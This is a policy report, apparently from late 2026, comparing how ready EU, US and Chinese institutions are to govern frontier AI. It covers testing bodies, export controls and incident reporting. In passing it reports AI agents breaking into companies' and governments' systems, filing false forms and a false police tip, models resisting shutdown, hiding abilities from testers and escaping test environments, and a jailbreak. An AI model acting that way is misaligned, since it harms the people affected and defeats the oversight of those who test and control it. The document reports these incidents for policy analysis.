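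A fairer comparison would measure the time between a new harm and an enforceable rule against it. The 2026 law that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers explained that such systems had become widely used since they adopted the AI Act. They agreed on the ban, the ninth listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, in May 2026, and it took effect seven months later, on 2 December. Victims of earlier "nudification" apps had already waited longer than that.

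The ban's wording may help it last. It applies even to a company whose system was not designed to make such images, if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers set the state of the art as the standard for those safeguards, so a developer in 2028 will have to keep up with the methods of 2028 even if no one amends the law.

Broad duties make it hard for companies to tell in advance what will count as reasonable. They also move some of the slow work from the legislature to standards bodies, regulators and courts, which still have to work out the details. That was the part of the AI Act that ran late.

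Counting only new statutes makes governments look slower than they are, because they can act much faster than any of these timetables when they already have the power. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Whether slow adoption gives governments time

Whether governments can keep up with AI may depend more on how fast it changes society than on how fast its abilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still needs clinical trials that take years.

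Kapoor and colleagues group views of AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. They think many AI chief executives see the potential but expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, while others see the obstacles and treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, which in the medical example would mean asking how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient. Their argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

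If they are right, governments have more time than the benchmarks suggest, at least for effects that depend on wide use, such as job losses. Only 22 per cent of American businesses were using AI in August 2026. Kapoor and colleagues also had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Still, use among large companies rose by nine percentage points in seven months, which is not especially slow. Governments also face organisational obstacles. The EU's missing standards and unfinished national authorities are the same kind of obstacle that slows a hospital's adoption of AI.

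The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that some harms don't depend on AI being widely adopted. One person with one model could attack a hospital's computers, even if the hospital had never used AI. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI's system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. It also drafted repairs, but an attacker with the same ability could skip that step.

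Falling prices make this worse. An attack that needs $1 million of compute today would cost less than $1,000 in five years if prices fell fourfold a year, or in under three years if they fell 13-fold a year. Criminals who want to make a biological weapon also need materials and a laboratory, but attacks on software need very little besides the software.

AI can also affect AI research before it is widely adopted, since developers use new models internally first. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this was happening at one company. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably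 explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other people cannot properly check the estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against such risks. Their advice is sensible, but it requires thousands of organisations to change, which they expect to happen slowly. That slowness leaves governments with less time to deal with this kind of harm.

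### Which rules lag

Rules that depend on a technical number are among the most likely to fall behind. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then in December 2026, three years after the EU agreed on its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer will need only about a 27th as much compute for the same result. Some models as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind will therefore fall below the threshold. The European Commission can change the number, or apply the extra duties to a model below it, without a new Act. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold, and the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Both thresholds are the kind of easily corrected decision that Collingridge recommended.

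The rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, lag because they need standards, inspectors and national authorities, which take years to set up however well the law is written. Bans on particular uses need much less preparation and hold up better as models change. The eight original bans took effect on time in February 2025, and newer models have not made social scoring harder to define.

The lag is most dangerous for abilities that could do serious damage within weeks of a model's release, because no legislature can draft and pass a law that quickly. To act in days, a government needs general rules already in force, such as a duty on developers to test models and report incidents, and officials with the authority to order a model fixed or withdrawn. The EU has had duties of this kind since August 2025 and has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

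## How ready are American institutions?

Most frontier developers are American companies, so they are subject to American officials and courts. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models within days of their release, even though it had no law written for frontier AI. At the time, the European Commission could not yet fine a developer. The American record is uneven across the four abilities that make up governance readiness. The government has excellent experts but too few of them, and it often makes decisions without their input. It learns about accidents mostly from the companies responsible. Its legal power is large but improvised, and its plans for protecting hospitals, banks and utilities have little new funding.

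### The government's testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which put DeepSeek eight months behind the American frontier, is the government's main tester of AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

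CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that CAISI can test these three companies' models before and after release, and that the companies may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions help testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, which they would learn little about if the model only refused their requests.

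According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI employs some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But it received only $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

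Britain's testing body, AISI, is much better funded than its US counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. The two ratios probably use different figures for CAISI, since IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million.

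CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes this partly as a struggle over which officials would control testing. The halt does not seem to cover Chinese models, since CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. Americans can therefore read their government's assessment of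 a Chinese model but not of more capable American models.

More recently, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more of the money and attention it needs.

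Even a well-funded CAISI would have trouble testing AI agents, which carry out long series of steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, whose argument about slow adoption appears in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Testers used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Now they have to examine every step, because an agent can get the right result and still make a serious mistake on the way.

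### What companies show the government

In January 2024, the Commerce Department began requiring developers whose models posed national security risks to report their safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The Biden administration based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. Trump revoked the executive order behind it about a year later, on his first day back in office.

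His own administration returned to the subject after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump called off a first signing of an executive order because he didn't want to slow innovation. He signed one on 2 June, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

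- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies would develop classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director would use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Officials would design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore see a model earlier than if the 30 days came just before public release, as people often describe them. But the order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

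The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find a risk.

The administration finished the framework by the start of August but has not published it. Officials and companies don't have to release the results of reviews or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". His comment is some evidence that voluntary access works, but OpenAI has good reason to speak politely about the process.

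Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework itself. The White House argues that parts of the process need to stay secret and that security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

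Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model on them. The government has a less obvious reason to hide which companies take part or what law it is relying on. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the national security law publication Lawfare, points out that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

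In September the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report of a Politico story. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, although AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none from its US counterpart, CAISI, which may have reported its findings privately. The request delays a second opinion from AISI, which has a larger team and has already found real problems.

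### How Commerce switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and nearly two months before the framework was due. A researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to the administration. Officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to get Fable 5's help with hacking. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls the discussions that followed inside the government "frenzied".

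On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Commerce did not publish the letter. It reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules about foreign military intelligence, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

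The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. It objected that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also had to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, because the first letter had apparently barred them from using their company's model. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos that week.

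Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with extra safeguards, 19 days after the first letter. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned only in part and was still limited to approved American institutions later in July. Officials did not make clear which changes or assurances had persuaded them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

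OpenAI had meanwhile been preparing to release GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners. The company said it did not want this kind of government screening to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide release.

### Whether fast improvisation counts as readiness

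Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group. In the group's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued in August that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Trump had expressly stated in the June order that it should not be read as authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic apply for licences. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after that, and Conner thinks it did so with Anthropic's treatment in mind.

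He is probably right about the pressure. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product because it refused or failed to satisfy officials will feel more pressure to comply with a request. But OpenAI may also have wanted to cooperate for its own reasons, and one delayed release doesn't show how the system will work for every model.

It is doubtful that export law gives Commerce the power it used. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But Anthropic's customers receive the model's answers, not its weights, and those answers don't exist until somebody asks a question. The bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access alone is not a release, according to a Harvard Law Review essay that calls the rules a strained fit.

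Commerce could have tried listing the models as controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the administration could not lawfully have used the June order to set up licensing without support from an existing law or a new one from Congress. Anthropic complied at once, so the argument over the export rules is largely untested, and a company that contested them might win.

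Using an old law is not in itself a failing. The Biden administration also had to stretch a law from 1950 to collect safety test results, and in an emergency a government will use whatever powers it has. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The speed was also an achievement. If Fable 5 had been about to cause a disaster, three days would have been far better than the 12 months California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force.

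The June action looks weaker when judged by how officials reached the decision. They got their information by chance from another company's researcher. Their own experts seem to have tested the model days earlier, but had little influence on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a "war of influence" among people close to the president. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. If Anthropic was right that older models had the same weakness, the withdrawal also left part of the problem in place, although the same jailbreak would have helped an attacker less on those models because they were less capable.

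The lack of a threshold is a bigger problem because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate a "supply chain risk". Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials would have treated the same flaw in another company's model the same way. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls such case-by-case intervention a "shadow AI policy".

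The tool also works only on some models. Anthropic could obey the letter because it runs its models on its own systems, but a letter would do nothing about copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with these models, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

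Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This would keep most of the speed and remove much of the guesswork. The law would still need to require officials to consult technical experts, or the next decision could be lawful but just as badly informed. The June action shows that the United States can act quickly against a closed American model, but not that officials can reliably choose the right model to act against.

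### State laws and the effort to override them

States have passed the clearest American rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, already in force, normally gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

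The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making such rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list the laws it considered "onerous". *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, identifies California's and Colorado's laws as likely targets.

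An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that existing federal law overrides the state law, or persuade Congress to pass a law that does. On 20 March the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) described them as a request to make the administration's AI policy permanent. In July the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing, was still a discussion draft. A narrower bill from Republican congressman Nate Moran would require companies to report AI incidents.

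A single national law would give developers one set of deadlines, and federal agencies can use classified information that a state office doesn't have. But if Congress or the courts removed the state laws before a federal law replaced them, the country would lose its clearest legal duty to report serious AI incidents.

### What the 2026 incidents tested

Five events in 2026 show how quickly officials learned of a problem and who could have done something about it.

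| Event | Who knew first | When the affected government learned | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic develops Mythos | Anthropic, whose staff were using it by 24 February | By Anthropic's announcement in April | Anthropic, which kept it from the public |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June | A researcher at Amazon | Within days of the model's release | Anthropic; Commerce, through export controls |
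| OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face | OpenAI, before its announcement in July | By that announcement | OpenAI; prosecutors and regulators afterwards |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | September | OpenAI; Australia, once it knew |
| Anthropic models misuse American government websites, from May | Anthropic, in late September | By 9 October | Anthropic; the agencies concerned |

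The Australian case had the longest known delay between a breach and the developer telling the government about it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, Australian officials had no reason to check or repair a health system's website. They could have closed it themselves, but they could not shut down the agents, which OpenAI, an American company, ran under American law.

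American agencies also knew little about what AI models were doing on their own websites. Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public form in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The harms were small, but Anthropic found them months later by reviewing its own records. If a company had looked less carefully or kept quiet, the agencies might not have found out.

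California's law, SB 53, might not have helped in either case. It counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's computers without injuring anyone could fall outside both definitions, even though the break-in would be a useful warning of what a more capable agent might do.

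The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Obernolte cited it at a congressional hearing as a reason to strengthen CAISI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. But CAISI could not order OpenAI to change anything. Commerce had shown in June that it could use export controls to withdraw a model, but such controls made even less sense for an OpenAI model that had attacked an American company during OpenAI's own work.

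On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the incidents on government websites, the administration said AI companies must now notify affected parties and fix security problems involving their models. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* attributes the statement to the Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump had created five days earlier. The Force called reporting a national security duty, but the announcement included no known penalty or way to check compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one of the group's tasks is to examine whether the law should require such reports. It has 120 days to advise the president, so its report is due in early 2027.

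The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger legal authority. It can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices and, unlike CAISI, compel them to hand over evidence. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. But its investigation began in the summer, after some of the incidents, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president.

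### Protecting hospitals and banks

Officials who learn of a dangerous model in time still have to protect the people it could harm. The June order's plans for this are sensible. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and verify software flaws and get fixes to users. It also directed CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

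The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in the next fiscal year, and that it is unclear how agencies will pay for the help they are supposed to give state and local authorities. A rural hospital with one computer technician may need someone to install a fix more than another warning about a flaw. The order also sped up the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but only for federal agencies.

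The public cannot easily judge whether the clearinghouse works, because its terms are among the records that Protect Democracy has failed to obtain. It would help to know how many flaws the clearinghouse has found, how long repairs took to reach hospitals, and how many hospitals installed them. Publishing these totals would not reveal where the flaws are.

### The case for light regulation

Many people in and around the administration think the government needs few new powers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that CAISI already tests models before release without a licensing law. It cites a proposal by policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to share models with new abilities a few weeks early, so that officials could find threats and respond through existing channels. The agreements with five companies and OpenAI's submission of Astra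 support this view. Companies also have an interest in taking part, since a disaster would drive away customers and bring stricter laws.

Voluntary access is weakest when a company disagrees with the government or is short of time. A developer that is losing to a competitor may not want to wait 30 days, and officials who find a problem need a way to require a fix. The administration seems to have reached the same conclusion in June, when it applied export controls to a company that already had a testing agreement.

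A second argument is that detailed rules go out of date, as compute thresholds do when algorithms improve. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says that extra training that uses little compute can also give a model new abilities without taking it over the threshold. It recommends using compute only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and a requirement to report incidents. The June order avoids a fixed number by letting the NSA decide which models are dangerous enough to be covered. This threshold is easy to update, but the tests are classified, so developers can't be sure where it is without asking.

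Defenders of light regulation also point out that existing law applies to AI. The June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and the FTC has shown that consumer law applies to AI companies. Criminal law works well against a criminal who asks a model to attack a bank, but less well when an agent breaks in without instructions, because the main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors and the FTC also act mostly after the harm has occurred.

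Much of this caution comes from competition with China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, said that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). RANE warned that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The June withdrawal also gave foreign customers reason to worry. At a summit that month, President Macron of France said that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Customers who download a Chinese open-weight model avoid that risk but take on others.

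But Macron was complaining about unpredictable power, and leaving AI unregulated did not prevent it. After the June interventions, some people in the industry even wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The James Madison Institute had warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whoever held office. Congress never created one, but the administration used the export rules as one. A law with published criteria and quick court review would give companies more protection from such abuse than they have now.

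## How ready are Chinese institutions?

Since August 2023, companies have had to go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Congress never created a similar requirement, so China's regulators have clearer legal power over chatbots than American officials do. But Chinese officials designed the system mainly to control what chatbots tell people, and they learn little from it about whether a model could attack a power grid, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. In 2026 they began writing more rules for those dangers, but many are still voluntary or in draft.

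### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The system rests on three regulations, according to a law-firm review, Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. They cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, and generative AI. Suppose a start-up in Shanghai has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot. It has to do four main things:

1. File its algorithm with the CAC, along with its own assessment of the algorithm's safety.
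2. Test the model against a technical standard. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 24.KG, a Kyrgyz news site, at least 96 per cent of the training data must count as "safe", and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers.
3. Apply through Shanghai's cyberspace office, which passes the application to the national CAC.
4. Display the model's name and filing number, and label what the chatbot produces. Since September 2025 companies have had to add a visible notice for people and a hidden one in the file's metadata for software.

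A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register the app with the local office. By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier it had 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Most of the recent growth is therefore in apps that use models the CAC already knows about.

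The generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public in China. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it in its own research for months without filing it as a service.

Regulators enforce the rules, and the penalties in Mondaq's review mostly involved forbidden content or missing filings. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar material. By that month, platforms working under the same regulator had removed more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. Newer rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

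In China, "safe" AI has a political meaning as well as the ordinary one. Unsafe training data includes material about subverting state power, as well as violence and discrimination. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that political requirements increasingly appear in the technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A chatbot could refuse every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still write working malware for a user who said it was for a security test.

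### Rules for severe risks

China has several measures that deal with cyberattacks, biological misuse or loss of control, but they differ greatly in force.

| Measure | Who is responsible | Status | What it does about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | In force since January 2026 | Promises risk monitoring in general terms |
| Ethics review measures | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Issued in April 2026 | Make companies set up committees to review projects before they start |
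| Policy on AI agents | CAC, industry ministry and economic planners | Issued in May 2026 | Tells developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from bad behaviour by agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, a standards committee | Published in September 2026, not binding | Lists risks, including loss of control, and ways to reduce them |
| Agent safety standard | Standards bodies | In drafting, would be mandatory | Would set national safety requirements for agents |
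| Export controls on AI | Commerce and science ministries | Proposed in October 2026 | Would ban exports of AI with strong hacking abilities |

The law at the top of the table is the weakest constraint on developers. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, notes that the clause creates no new binding duties for them. The ethics measures are stronger and apply before a company has a product to file. But a company's own committee can do the first review, so the result depends on how willing the committee is to rule against the company. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the draft list of such projects included highly autonomous decision systems.

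TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. In version 2.0, from 2025, it warned that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The Carnegie Endowment notes that version 2.0 is not binding but could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new laws.

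TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) draws much more on recent events. It describes models that reportedly refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also raises the possibility that AI will improve itself in ways people can't predict or control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* observes that an appendix on agents treats them rather like employees. The appendix says each agent should have its own identity and as little access as possible, and a person should approve risky actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials.

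The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. An American official who reads that China takes "AI safety" seriously could easily misunderstand what Beijing means by the term.

The export proposal could have the most direct effect on frontier models. It would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Leading models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

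- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models already did.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on performance, use, safety or some other measure.

The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to stop attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the licences are also meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. Like the US Commerce Department in June, Chinese officials are using a trade power to control AI. But export controls apply only to what leaves the country, so even a final version of these rules would not stop a company from building a model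 that can escape a sandbox, or from selling it within China.

### What Chinese officials can find out

In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His government probably can't test them properly, because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. American officials are in a better position, because they can download the best Chinese open-weight models and test them.

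Chinese institutions may also not know enough about dangerous abilities in Chinese models. China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment says it is not set up to test frontier models. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, runs safety evaluations, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes companies registering to take part. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but the Chinese government has not proposed this, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

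An incident from the summer of 2026 shows the gap in Chinese oversight. Researchers at Britain's AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the controls of a test environment. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters's questions about it. Unlike some American models, Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, but a Chinese regulator would still want to know before release that a model could get around such controls.

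China has plenty of experts to call on. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety group in May, where they discussed 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Companies supply some of this expertise, which helps keep the standards practical but also lets them influence the rules that apply to them. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, helped prepare the standard for testing chatbots.

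Experts disagree about how urgent the worst risks are. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. In May 2026 an expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said severe risks had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials hadn't made up their minds about them. By September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, was publicly calling for vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

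Chinese officials should hear quickly about some kinds of accident. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators have four hours to tell the provincial regulator about a fairly serious cybersecurity incident. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical incidents. But the Chinese rules cover networks in general. China has a separate guide for generative AI, and its examples of incidents that companies may have to report at once include serious violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks. An AI agent that escaped a test without damaging anything might not clearly fall under either document.

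### How careful Chinese developers are

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for risks. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, described this as "a surprising consensus" with American developers. Independent ratings suggest that the companies still have work to do on safety. One is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI.

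| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | D- | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C- | C- | F | D- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba score closest to OpenAI on current harms, as one would expect if Chinese regulators mostly check content. Both fail on assessing severe risks. The difference may be partly because Chinese companies publish little, and reviewers can't give much credit for tests they never see.

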